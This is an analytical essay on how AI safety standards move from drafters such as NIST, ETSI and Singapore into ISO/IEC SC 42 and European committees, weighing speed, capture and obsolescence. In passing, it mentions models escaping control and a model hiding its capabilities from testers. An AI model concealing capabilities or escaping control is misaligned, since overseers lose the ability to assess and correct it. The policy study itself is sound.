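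Others worry about competition. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe thinks many of the safety concerns are "very genuinely held", but sees a conflict of interest. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Many of them release open-weight models, which customers can run on their own computers. The same article cites a Mozilla report from September that put such models just over four months behind the best closed American ones.

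A testing rule can favour large companies even if everyone follows the same procedure. If tests hypothetically cost $10 million per model, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford them, but a small developer might have to cancel a release. SAFA would also write the benchmarks that decide which models need testing, so its founders could influence which competitors have to pay.

The plan for the first round would mainly burden the founders and leave out Meta and many open-model developers, so the cartel accusation doesn't fit it very well. But the developers left out could later have to meet standards they had no part in writing. Leaving them out also weakens the safety argument for the plan, because Hassabis warned that within 18 months dangerous capabilities could exist in open-source models beyond any government's control. His July proposal included open-source representatives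 on the board, and doing the same would be a sensible start for SAFA.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted stronger oversight than Hassabis did. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared his preferred regulator to the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency, and reported that it could block a model immediately. Anthropic has since shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report certain imminent risks.

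The bill exempts small rivals by covering only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. But the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that there is a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. That power is considerably narrower than the one Axios described in July. Even a company that asks for binding rules may draft them so that regulators can rarely use them against it.

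## How a draft moves from its first host to a formal standards body

A company group, a non-profit or a government institute can publish a good text, but only the members of ISO and IEC can turn it into an international standard. Somebody has to bring the text to SC 42, either as a starting point for a new project or as a finished document for the committee to adopt. Adoption is faster, mainly because the committee can change so little, whereas a new project lets it rewrite everything.

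### Proposing a new project

People who write a draft outside SC 42 usually need a national body, such as ANSI or BSI, to propose it for them. The proposal then goes to the ordinary ballot, which requires, among other things, that five participating members commit experts. ISO/IEC allow two exceptions to that requirement. If a proposal wins the vote but attracts too few experts, the proposer can ask for a further four-week ballot to find more. If SC 42 can document that very few of its members have the necessary knowledge, it can ask the technical management board for permission to start with fewer than five.

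The second exception seems to fit frontier AI, since few governments have tested unreleased models. But using it would let a handful of rich countries write the text while everyone else judged it from outside, which would give up much of what SC 42 offers.

Once SC 42 accepts the project, the outside text is only a working draft. The experts can rewrite it as they like, but the committee must approve any expansion of the project's scope by a two-thirds vote. The text's original authors can defend it only if a national body or a liaison organisation appoints them to the working group.

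### Liaison status

Liaison lets an outside organisation take part in its own name, without a vote. A category A organisation can comment on all the committee's drafts, supply experts who may lead projects, and propose new projects. A category C organisation joins a single working group, where it can help write the text but cannot lead projects or propose new ones. Category B is for intergovernmental bodies that want to follow the work. SC 42 admits an organisation by a two-thirds vote, after the ISO and IEC offices consult the national body of the country where the organisation has its headquarters.

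The eligibility rules exclude several hosts that write AI safety drafts. A liaison organisation must be non-profit, so OpenAI or Google could not become one. Category A also requires membership to be open worldwide or across a broad region. METR and the university centres have staff rather than members, so they would struggle to qualify. Category C has fewer conditions, but the Directives still describe liaison organisations as multinational and having members.

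An association such as the Frontier Model Forum comes closer to qualifying for liaison, although SC 42 could reasonably question how open a group of frontier developers is. The rules therefore seem to make liaison easier for a group of AI companies than for the non-profits that check on them. This is probably unintended, because ISO and IEC wrote the rules with trade associations and professional societies in mind.

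### Adopting a finished text

Until October 2026, JTC 1 had two shortcuts for documents that another organisation had already finished. Under the fast track, a participating member or a category A liaison could send an existing standard straight to the enquiry ballot. Under the PAS procedure, JTC 1 first recognised an organisation as a submitter, and the organisation could then send in its own specifications. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (1999) set a nominal target of eleven months for the PAS procedure. ToIP's *Summary JTC1 PAS process within ISO*, a guide from a group that writes specifications for digital trust, allows 12 weeks for the ballot and 8 for translation.

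A small group could submit its draft through an organisation that the standards body already recognised. The Joint Development Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, submitted specifications on behalf of its projects and helped them prepare the paperwork.

The abbreviation PAS, for "publicly available specification", causes a lot of confusion because it is used in three ways. At ISO and IEC, a PAS is a type of document that ranks below a full standard. JTC 1's PAS procedure, however, produced full international standards. BSI uses the name for documents that an outside sponsor commissions and pays for, with BSI managing the drafting. A developer that claims to follow "a PAS" could mean any of these.

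A single adoption process has since replaced both shortcuts, as Rossi announced. It offers two routes for outside texts, and the table compares both with an ordinary proposal.

| Route | Who can use it | What they submit | Voting before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| New project | National bodies, category A liaisons, other committees, ISO and IEC management | An outline or first draft | The ordinary sequence, with up to 36 months to reach the approval stage |
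| Adoption, proposed from within the committee | Participating members, category A liaisons, SC 42's secretariat | A published document from any source, with its owner's consent | 4 weeks to decide whether to start, then 12 weeks on the text |
| Adoption, through a recognised submitter | An organisation that SC 42 has approved | Its own published document and an explanatory report | 8 weeks for recognition, then 4 and 12 weeks for each document |

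In both kinds of adoption, SC 42's participating members decide by a two-thirds majority whether to start. All national bodies then vote on the text under the usual enquiry rules. Voting takes 16 weeks, or 24 if the organisation also needs recognition. A recognised submitter keeps its status for two years at first and must normally submit a document within six months.

Any participating member of SC 42 could therefore propose STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, if its authors agreed. They would have to settle copyright and patent questions and say who would maintain the standard.

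If national bodies find a technical mistake and SC 42's chair decides that it requires an immediate change, the adoption ends. The text can then go through ordinary development, unless its owner has ruled that out. The chair can save less urgent comments for a later revision and publish the document unchanged.

*Preparing a Specification for PAS Submission* (Newberry, 2023) recommended the old PAS procedure for standards that were experimental or changing rapidly. This advice is questionable for AI safety because experimental texts are the most likely to need changes, and the procedure allowed almost none. Such a text could be rejected or published with its mistakes. The SL5 security standard, for example, is still so preliminary that it would be more suitable as a working draft than as a candidate for adoption.

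The old procedure could also bypass the specialists. In 2023 OASIS, a consortium that writes software standards, prepared to submit its format for security advisories. It warned its own committee that the ballot would go to the whole of JTC 1 instead of the cyber security experts in SC 27, and that OASIS would refuse substantive technical changes because the work was already approved. OASIS showed SC 27 the text beforehand, but it didn't have to. Under the new rules, an AI text must first win a vote in the relevant committee, and the committee's chair and manager advise the submitter. This should reveal problems earlier, though it still doesn't let the experts redraft the text.

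### NIST's zero drafts

NIST has designed a process in which it writes a preliminary standard, called a "zero draft," outside the formal system with public comment, then submits it to a standards body as a proposal. NIST began the pilot in March 2025 after people involved in AI standards had repeatedly told it that standards were needed quickly and that many more kinds of experts should help write them.

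NIST first asks which topics to prioritise and picks some of them. It then publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it after further comments. Anyone can contribute by email or by organising a listening session. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* also lists NIST's AI consortium and a working group of federal agencies as sources of input. Written submissions become public, so outsiders can compare what a company asked for with what NIST changed, which they could not do with the private comments on STREAM.

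NIST offered four topics and chose two for the pilot. The table shows their status as of 30 July 2026, when NIST last updated its project page.

| Topic | What the draft would cover | State |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of AI models and datasets | Fields that public documentation should or could include | Initial public draft, open for comment until 16 September |
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | A general framework for planning these activities | Outline from 2025 |
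| Concepts and terms for AI systems | The layers, components and roles in an AI system | Possible later topic |
| Risks of synthetic content | Terms for measures such as watermarking, and ways to evaluate them | Possible later topic |

The documentation draft could originally have covered whole AI systems, but NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) limited it to models and datasets. That outline already followed ISO and IEC drafting conventions to suit the committee that would eventually receive it. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) turned it into a full draft that July, in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) called the full draft the first document released in the pilot.

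The testing draft is more relevant to safety, but it will be very general. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) explains that the field is moving too fast for a specific technical standard. The draft would define terms, help an organisation choose an approach, and put particular methods in an appendix. It would not tell a laboratory how to test whether a model can help make a weapon.

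This caution is hard to reconcile with the priorities in NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026). It lists testing methods and metrics among the subjects that are urgently needed and ready for standardization, and test datasets as needing more scientific work. NIST may think that some methods are ready and others aren't, but the zero draft avoids specifying which.

The testing draft would go from NIST to INCITS/AI, the American committee that contributes to SC 42. INCITS/AI could decline to propose it, or SC 42 could decline to take it up. If both accept it, NIST does not expect to maintain the text and will have no more influence than an ordinary contributor.

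The pilot has not yet shown that it saves time. NIST took about 16 months from the announcement to produce its first full draft. If it submitted that draft in December 2026 and SC 42 immediately started a project that used the full 36 months to reach the approval stage, the text would reach that stage 57 months after the pilot began. ISO/IEC 42001 took 50 months in total. A thorough draft should need much less than 36 months, but if national bodies reopen questions that NIST thought it had settled, the public consultation will have added a stage without shortening the later ones.

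### From a British code to a European standard

Britain's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice moved much faster. It grew out of guidelines that the British and American cyber security agencies published in November 2023 and that agencies in other countries endorsed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned these guidelines into a voluntary code in January 2025. In April, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published a technical specification based on the code, TS 104 223, with a separate report on how to implement it.

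ETSI then used the specification as the basis for a full European standard, EN 304 223. Hall describes the procedure in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a post for DSIT. National standards organisations such as BSI collected comments and voted, and the AI Standards Hub held an online consultation on 6 November 2025. The process was due to end that December, and Hall now reports that ETSI has adopted the standard.

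The code therefore took about 11 months to get through the European procedure, but its authors had done much of the difficult work beforehand. Several governments already agreed on the principles, and developers could read the specification for months before the vote on the standard. The subject also helped, because companies have long experience of securing software, and a standard on protecting AI systems from attackers doesn't have to settle how dangerous a model may be. A draft on loss of control would have to settle that question, without similar experience to draw on.

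According to Hall, the European standard turns the earlier principles into clear, testable requirements for developers, system operators and those responsible for data. So a formal body can make a text more precise, at least when the first host has already established what the text should achieve.

### From a Singaporean toolkit to SC 42

Singapore started with software, a toolkit called AI Verify that tests AI systems against governance principles. It launched the toolkit in May 2022 and released it as open source in June 2023. It later wrote a starter kit for testing applications built on large language models. By April 2026, this work had led Singapore to propose ISO/IEC 42119-8. The draft covers benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

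The proposal came almost four years after the toolkit, and it only started SC 42's own process. The delay was useful because companies could run the toolkit before Singapore asked other countries to agree on a text. Singapore also had a vote and its own national body, so it did not need the liaison or sponsor that a university with an equally useful toolkit would have had to find.

Benchmarking should be easier to standardise than red teaming, because testers can give two systems the same questions and score the answers the same way. Red teaming depends partly on the attacker's imagination, so two capable teams could follow identical instructions and find different flaws. A standard could specify how much time and access the attackers get and what they must record, but a clean result would still depend on the team as well as the model.

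NIST notes that some people in AI use the term "red teaming" in ways that conflict with each other and with its use in other fields. NIST also says its staff contribute to two parts on red teaming in the same 42119 series, so Singapore's draft will have to fit with work that others are already shaping.

### Rapid approval and Open XML

Microsoft's Open XML, the file format behind Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents, shows what can go wrong when a powerful company wants a quick decision. Ecma International, an industry standards group, approved it in December 2006 and submitted it to JTC 1 on the fast track. National bodies had five months to vote on more than 6,000 pages.

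The first ballot closed on 2 September 2007. Among the participating members, 17 voted for the text and 15 against. Other countries voted 34 to 3 in favour. In the notation used earlier for SC 42's ballots, *a* = 17, *b* = 15, *c* = 34 and *d* = 3, so both conditions failed:

17 < 2 × 15  and  17 + 34 < 3 × (15 + 3).

Support among participating members was 53%, far below the required two-thirds. Negative votes came to 26%, just over the 25% maximum.

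Microsoft had experts on several of the national committees that decided these votes, and its business partners joined others. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the committee shortly before the decision. Microsoft acknowledged that an employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part, and called the offer a mistake. The Swedish institute annulled its vote, officially because one participant had voted more than once. Each country had one vote at JTC 1, but a multinational company could seek to influence the votes of many countries.

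Delegates met in Geneva in February 2008 to consider about a thousand proposed responses to the comments. In five days they could discuss only a minority individually, so they settled most of the others in a block vote. Enough countries then changed position for the text to pass, with 24 of 32 participating members in favour and 14% of all votes negative. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success, and ISO and IEC published the standard in November 2008.

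National bodies found many faults in the format during the fast track, Ecma changed the text, and a JTC 1 committee took over its maintenance. But an unsuccessful ballot followed by one crowded meeting was a poor way to review a document of that size. Under the ISO/IEC rules of 2026, the first ballot would have ended the adoption, and the text could have continued only through ordinary development.

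A safety standard backed by the largest AI developers could attract similar tactics. National committees would find them harder to resist if few of their members understood frontier models and most of those who did worked for those developers.

### UL 4600 and a consensus panel

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, is a more encouraging example. A small team led by Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, wrote the first draft with UL, an American safety standards organisation. A consensus panel of people from industry, government and elsewhere began reviewing the text in June 2019. UL published a draft for public comment that autumn and the first edition in April 2020.

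The standard requires a developer to write a safety case, the same kind of document that AISI's later template helps frontier developers write. It lists hazards and mistakes that the safety case must address, but does not prescribe a technology or a minimum number of test miles. This let the panel agree on what a developer had to consider without first agreeing on how to build a safe vehicle.

Specialists could give the draft a consistent structure more easily than a large group could have, and the panel could then challenge their assumptions. This is close to the sequence Cihon suggested for AI safety. But UL had an easier task than SC 42 would, because it ran its own panel and did not need a ballot of dozens of countries. It also kept both stages in one organisation, so the specialists knew from the start who would take over their text.

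### What the first host gives up

A committee may ask for a different kind of requirement than the original draft contains. Under ISO/IEC rules, a standard should, wherever possible, specify performance rather than a particular design. SC 42 might therefore ask to replace the SL5 standard's limit on how fast data can leave with a requirement that nobody can copy a model's weights within, say, 90 days. Developers could then find cheaper ways to comply, but an auditor would find it harder to check a claim about every possible theft than to inspect one physical limit.

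The rules also let a standard include options where countries have legitimate differences. Options could help a text pass when it would otherwise fail, for example because countries vet laboratory staff in different ways, but they could also weaken it. If a laboratory can choose between strict and lenient vetting, a customer learns little from the certificate unless it shows which option the laboratory chose. Changing "shall" to "should" has a similar effect, because a developer can ignore a recommendation and still comply.

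Authors who submit a finished text for adoption keep more control over it. A recognised submitter can withdraw its document at any time before publication, and can ask that it never go through ordinary development. Those who write the first draft for a new project have no comparable right. NIST accepts this loss of control in advance, which makes sense for an agency that wants other countries to treat the result as their own. A non-profit that cares mainly about one strict requirement might sensibly refuse to accept it.

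Revisions also become slower. The original organisation can keep maintaining an adopted standard, but it must repeat the adoption process for each revision, with at least another 16 weeks of voting. If SC 42 takes over maintenance instead, the committee decides what to change. If SC 42 adopted version 1 of STREAM and the authors then published version 2, developers would have to choose between the newer text and the official one.

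ISO and IEC hold the copyright in the international version and normally sell it, while the original owner keeps the copyright in its own version. ETSI's standards and NIST's drafts are free. To avoid paying, a small laboratory might rely on a free early draft that no longer matches the standard an auditor will use. But if the committee weakens the draft, the authors can keep their original available, and a regulator or customer who wants the stricter requirement can still ask for it by name.

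## Speed, technical maturity and the cost of consensus

A draft that enters SC 42 may take years to be published, partly because national bodies need weeks to read it, comment and vote. The committee may also have no settled knowledge to agree on, because nobody has yet shown which method works. Faster ballots shorten the procedure, but if that knowledge is missing, they only allow the committee to publish a guess sooner.

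From outside, it is hard to tell whether slow procedure or missing knowledge is delaying a standard. Experts held up by procedure finish a text early and then wait for ballots, while those who don't yet know enough produce no draft or keep reopening the one they have. SC 42's fixed voting and comment periods now add up to 38 weeks if each happens once, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 took 38 months from the approval of its project plan to publication. If those periods were about as long then, abolishing them all would have saved less than a quarter of that time.

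### How much AI changes during a project

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of task an AI system can complete on its own was doubling roughly every four months. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. If it doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) during a project of *t* months. The table applies this formula to SC 42's procedures, with a slower doubling time for comparison.

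| Period | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 weeks, the voting on a finished text put up for adoption | 1.9-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 38 weeks, all the fixed periods of an ordinary project | 4.5-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 18 months (4.5 doublings at the faster rate) | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| 36 months (9 doublings at the faster rate) | 512-fold | 35-fold |

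Suppose AI agents can handle one-hour tasks when a 36-month project begins. At the faster rate, they could handle 512-hour tasks, or about 13 working weeks, by the end. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but even 35-fold growth would make a test built around one-hour tasks far too easy.

When the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. By September 2026, about 14 months later, Epoch considered the test saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* A saturated test can't show which of two strong models is better. A committee that began a 24-month project to standardise Tier 4 on the day of its launch would have published the result ten months after the test stopped being useful.

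Management standards don't go out of date this quickly, because little in them depends on what models can do. The duties in ISO/IEC 42001 make as much sense for an agent that works alone for three months as for one that works for an hour. But the standard lasts partly because it is vague and sets no shared risk thresholds.

Detailed requirements can also last. Models' ability to complete longer tasks doesn't weaken the SL5 standard's limit on how fast data may leave a secure network. STREAM's rule that developers disclose whether they set a threshold before or after a test should also stay useful for a long time. The test questions, computing budgets and pass marks that drafters chose to suit current models go out of date fastest.

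General texts still go out of date when the technology changes in kind. SC 42 published its standard on AI concepts and its framework for machine-learning systems in 2022. By October 2025 it planned to amend both to cover AI agents, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce. About three years is a reasonable lifespan for a vocabulary, and far longer than Tier 4 lasted.

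### A study of standards for fairness

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi examined whether formal standards bodies can keep up with advanced AI. They interviewed 50 experts about standards for harmful bias in large language models. They chose this topic because it is complex but relatively mature as a policy subject, and warned that one case cannot represent every area of AI.

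Roberts and Ziosi sought a wide range of interviewees, including members of formal committees, members of competing groups such as business consortia, and users of standards in government and companies. Committee members have an interest in giving their own institution more work, and people from the competing groups have an interest in describing ISO as slow, so both groups' views call for caution. One interviewee said that to some committee members "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO". Roberts and Ziosi mostly report how common an opinion was in words such as "many" and "some", so the study is better evidence of what the problems are than of how widely experts agree about them.

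The case shows how a change in technology can unsettle a subject that experts thought they understood. Earlier AI systems often sorted people into categories, such as applicants to interview and applicants to reject, and an auditor could compare selection rates between groups. Under the American four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate may indicate discrimination. If an employer's system selects 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, the ratio is 38/50, or 76%, which is below the threshold.

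A language model writes text, so there is often no selection rate to compare. It may describe disabled people in demeaning terms in one answer and treat them fairly in the next. Developers build many products on the same model and update it often, so its biases can spread to all of them and change between versions. In 2024, when language models had been in mass use for more than a year, SC 42 published TS 12791, a technical specification on unwanted bias. It covers classification and regression (predicting a category or a number), and Roberts and Ziosi question how far it applies to language models.

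The interviewees also disagreed about whether a standards body should settle questions of fairness at all. Committees are used to resolving disagreements on technical grounds, and one SC 42 report avoids the moral question by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy. National laws also differ, and one participant said that using a standard based on the four-fifths rule would be illegal in Britain. More research could improve the measurement of bias, but it couldn't determine which conception of fairness a country should adopt, so disagreement about values delays a standard even when the technical knowledge is available.

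Wider participation can add to the delay. Some interviewees had seen newcomers reopen questions a group had almost settled, often because people could not attend consistently. Faster committee work would not solve other problems the study found with who takes part and with firms' willingness to adopt the standards.

Roberts and Ziosi favour dividing the work between the formal bodies and new organisations. They also consider two alternatives, which are to replace the formal bodies with new organisations or to have the formal bodies use faster procedures.

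### Why the internet's engineers beat ISO

Newer organisations have replaced a formal standards body before. ISO tried to write the standards that let computer networks exchange data, but support went to bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers that still maintains many of the internet's protocols. The internet's engineers already had their protocols running on networks while ISO's committees were negotiating a rival set.

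An early lead matters a great deal for a network. Suppose a firm gains *v* from each organisation it can connect to, and must choose between a protocol with 1,000 users and one with 100. It will choose the larger network unless the smaller one's technical advantages are worth more than 900*v* to it. Each new user then makes the larger network more attractive to the next firm. As with other compatibility standards, no regulator had to make firms adopt the engineers' protocols.

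Safety precautions usually don't spread this way. When a competitor takes a precaution, a developer's benefit from taking it (*b* in the earlier notation) barely rises. If the competitor skips the precaution and releases its model sooner, the developer's cost *c* may even rise. Most firms could therefore ignore a new organisation's safety standard, even an excellent one written in three months. This is the main reason Roberts and Ziosi want to keep the formal bodies, which have established certification processes and produce standards that governments already rely on.

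The internet's engineers could also check their work quickly, because anyone could see whether two computers had exchanged a message. When testers find no dangerous capability in an AI model, the model may be safe, the testers may have missed something, or the model may have hidden what it can do. A fast-moving group working on safety would still have to decide what counts as evidence that a method works, which could take longer than writing the standard.

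The comparison with the internet still supports Cihon's advice about early work. Engineers tried the internet's protocols in practice before asking everyone to agree on them, and safety researchers can do the same with test methods and containment measures. But the comparison offers no guidance on how to get a reluctant firm to adopt the result.

### Europe's attempt to speed up a committee

Europe offers direct evidence on faster procedures. CEN and CENELEC, two of its three official standards organisations, run a joint committee, JTC 21, that is writing standards for the EU AI Act. The standards cover systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. If the European Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal duties.

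The dates below come mainly from an overview by Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023, updated 2025) and the JTC 21 secretariat's slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).

| Date | What happened | When the standards were due |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | JTC 21 held its first meeting | No date yet |
| May 2023 | The Commission requested the standards | April 2025 |
| August 2024 | JTC 21's chair gave a new estimate | End of 2025 |
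| April 2025 | The committee missed the deadline | Partly in 2026 |
| June 2025 | The Commission replaced its request | August 2026 |
| September 2025 | The secretariat projected delivery of the first standards | Between July and December 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures | Last quarter of 2026 |

The secretariat told EU governments that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, that consensus took time, and that many of the experts were new to drafting them. These reasons involve both missing knowledge and procedure. Pouget and colleagues point out that European standards bodies have also been late with standards for medical devices and radio equipment. Manufacturers have made both for decades, so some of JTC 21's delay probably has little to do with AI.

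CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the exceptional measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the ordinary working groups would then receive them for information and final comments. Each draft would still go to a public enquiry, where every national member could vote and comment. But if the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the text without the usual formal vote and leave the comments for the next version.

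CEN and CENELEC had already made room for the work two weeks earlier. ETUC reported that they had postponed registering new projects not directly linked to the Commission's request until the enquiries on the requested standards were complete.

Several key people involved opposed the measures, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that drafters thought the streamlined process would probably do serious harm to standardisation. Critics objected that a smaller drafting circle and fewer stages would weaken consensus. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that the enquiry remained open to all. The committee's chair then wrote an implementation plan that took the concerns into account.

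The critics' strongest argument concerns the handling of comments. Unlike in an ordinary SC 42 project, a country could point out a technical mistake during the enquiry, and CEN and CENELEC could still publish the standard with the mistake in it. Companies might then build their systems around a requirement that the committee already intended to change. JTC 21 was due to start on the next version immediately after publication, but that would mean more work for the same overstretched experts.

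The progress of individual drafts is more informative than the overall delay. On 14 October 2025, the working group on quality management agreed unanimously on the text of EN 18286, which sets out how providers of high-risk systems should organise and document their work. A month later, JTC 21 still had no working drafts on dataset quality or on managing bias, and tentatively expected them in December. All three projects belonged to the same committee and answered the same request, so the rules of procedure were much the same, and the subject probably explains much of the difference. Quality management had long-established models to follow, whereas experts were still arguing about how to measure bias. Differences in staffing may also have contributed.

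CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. This was more than 14 months after the original deadline, but only nine months after the drafters agreed. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard published in support of the Act. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission's decision to cite it took effect. In early December, the law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2026) still described it as the first of its kind.

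The other requested standards were further behind. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed risk management, datasets, bias, cyber security and conformity assessment as under development in July 2026. JTC 21 had also published EN 18274, on the skills of professional AI ethicists, but it is not among the standards the secretariat listed in response to the Commission's request.

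The structure of the trustworthiness framework had changed during development. In November 2025 it had two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 the data sheet listed separate parts on logging, transparency and human oversight. Shortening the final vote is unlikely to help a committee much while it is still deciding how to divide its subject.

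ETSI, the third official European standards organisation, and JTC 21 have both worked on cyber security standards for AI. ETSI published its baseline standard, EN 304 223, on 15 January 2026, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026). JTC 21 had a complete draft of its standard by November 2025 but was still working on it in July 2026. ETSI could build on the British code, while JTC 21 had to write requirements that the European Commission would accept as matching the AI Act. The Commission says that about a dozen officials reviewed all the committee's drafts against the Act in February 2025. Giving a standard legal force can therefore slow the drafting even when the subject is fairly mature.

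Committees can also save time by agreeing on less. Pouget and colleagues explain that a working group may settle a dispute by leaving out the controversial parts, so the standard no longer covers everything the Commission asked for. Press reports in May 2025 suggested that JTC 21's first batch would cover the legal requirements only partly. This is a serious failure for AI safety because the disputed clauses are likely to be the ones that set limits on risk.

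The EU eventually changed the Act's timetable to suit the standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act in July, moving the start of the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and the start of those for AI safety components in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) attributes the postponement to the need to get harmonised standards and other support in place. Waiting for consensus gave companies more time to prepare, but people whose job applications go through a high-risk system must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection.

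### Dividing the work between fast and slow hosts

Roberts and Ziosi doubt that faster procedures would be enough. ISO's existing faster procedures are still slow compared with AI development, and less scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the process, as the Open XML affair suggests. Roberts and Ziosi want formal bodies to focus on established "trailing-edge" problems, mainly through management and process standards, and leave "leading-edge" technical methods to more agile partners such as government AI institutes and industry consortia.

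They compare AI with shipping containers. One standard can give a container manufacturer the dimensions and performance requirements it needs, but an AI developer also needs supporting documents. A formal standard could require developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, while a separate specification set out the tasks, tools and scoring. When the tasks became too easy for newer models, the partner could update its specification without dozens of countries having to vote again on the testing requirement.

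Some of the connections this would need already exist. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many company members, have liaisons with SC 42. Roberts and Ziosi found that formal bodies had weaker links with government AI institutes, although the institutes do much of the work on testing. The EU has made a similar division. JTC 21 is writing the standards for high-risk systems, while a code of practice sets out how providers of general-purpose models can comply. The evidence from JTC 21 is therefore about relatively familiar uses of AI, and a formal committee would probably find a standard on loss of control even harder to write.

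It makes more sense to divide the work between formal bodies and non-profits by how often a requirement will need to change than by how detailed it is. Formal bodies can write detailed requirements when the subject is mature enough, as ISO/IEC technical specifications and ETSI's baseline for AI security show. Non-profits can also write texts that last for years, and STREAM's reporting rules may be one example.

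### How far the fairness case applies to catastrophic risk

The findings on speed apply well to catastrophic risk. Rapid changes in models affect tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons just as they affect tests for bias, and testers may need to redesign the weapons tests whenever models gain new tools. These tests also require access to unreleased models and sometimes secret information, which strengthens the case for leaving the methods to government institutes.

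The argument about values applies less directly. Countries disagree about what fairness means, but hardly anyone wants an AI system to help cause a pandemic, so delegates might quickly agree that developers should prevent that. They would still disagree about how likely it is, how small the remaining risk must be and how much a developer should spend to reduce it. Research could narrow the disagreements about evidence, but not about how much risk is acceptable.

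The rules also differ in how many organizations they concern. Fairness standards concern every employer, bank and hospital that uses a language model, and the right test depends on how each uses it. Rules for containing an agent during training concern a few developers in similar facilities. Such a small group could learn fairly quickly what works, but it would need outsiders to judge whether the rules protect everyone else.

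The advice to wait until a subject is established is the hardest to apply to AI safety. Pouget and colleagues use food safety as an example of a mature field, where experts can set a limit for lead in a type of food because laboratories can measure it and long experience supports the limit. Researchers can also learn about bias from many observable cases. Nobody can wait for a series of AI catastrophes to establish a safe threshold, so drafters have to rely on simulations, near misses and experience from other industries. This evidence may never justify as much confidence as people can have in a food standard.

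If a bias standard arrives two years late, people suffer unfair decisions in the meantime, but a court or employer can put some of them right. A catastrophe during those two years might be irreversible. So the greater the possible harm, the stronger the case for a provisional rule based on incomplete evidence, provided that somebody can change it quickly. Roberts and Ziosi's proposal allows for this, because the formal bodies' faster partners can publish such rules. The formal bodies would then contribute little to the most urgent rules until later.

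### The danger of standardising too early

An early standard can entrench a poor method. Once auditors have trained their staff on a test, customers have written it into contracts and developers have adapted their models to pass it, they all have a reason to keep it. Developers may become very good at passing the test while the danger shifts to something it doesn't measure. If a law refers to the standard, it may continue to protect companies that follow a method experts have abandoned.

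TS 12791, SC 42's specification on bias, poses a milder version of this risk. Its methods may suit the classification systems it covers, and the title makes that limit clear to specialists. But purchasing staff may miss the limit and take a supplier's claim to follow the specification as evidence that a language model is fair.

The usual reply is that committees can revise their standards, as SC 42 plans to do with amendments on AI agents. The European Commission can also withdraw a standard's citation from the Official Journal if the standard proves inadequate. Provisional documents limit the damage too. Developers had nine months to try ETSI's AI security requirements before these became a full European standard, and the six-year limit on an ISO/IEC publicly available specification at least ensures that someone reviews it.

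Revision works well when a field changes slowly, but less well when it changes rapidly. A standard's technical content is already old when it is published. If drafters settle the content a year before publication and the committee doesn't revise it for three years after, users will be following methods between one and four years old. Tier 4 went from very difficult to saturated in 14 months. Labelling a technical specification provisional doesn't make its replacement quicker to write, and a customer may treat it as final because nothing better exists.

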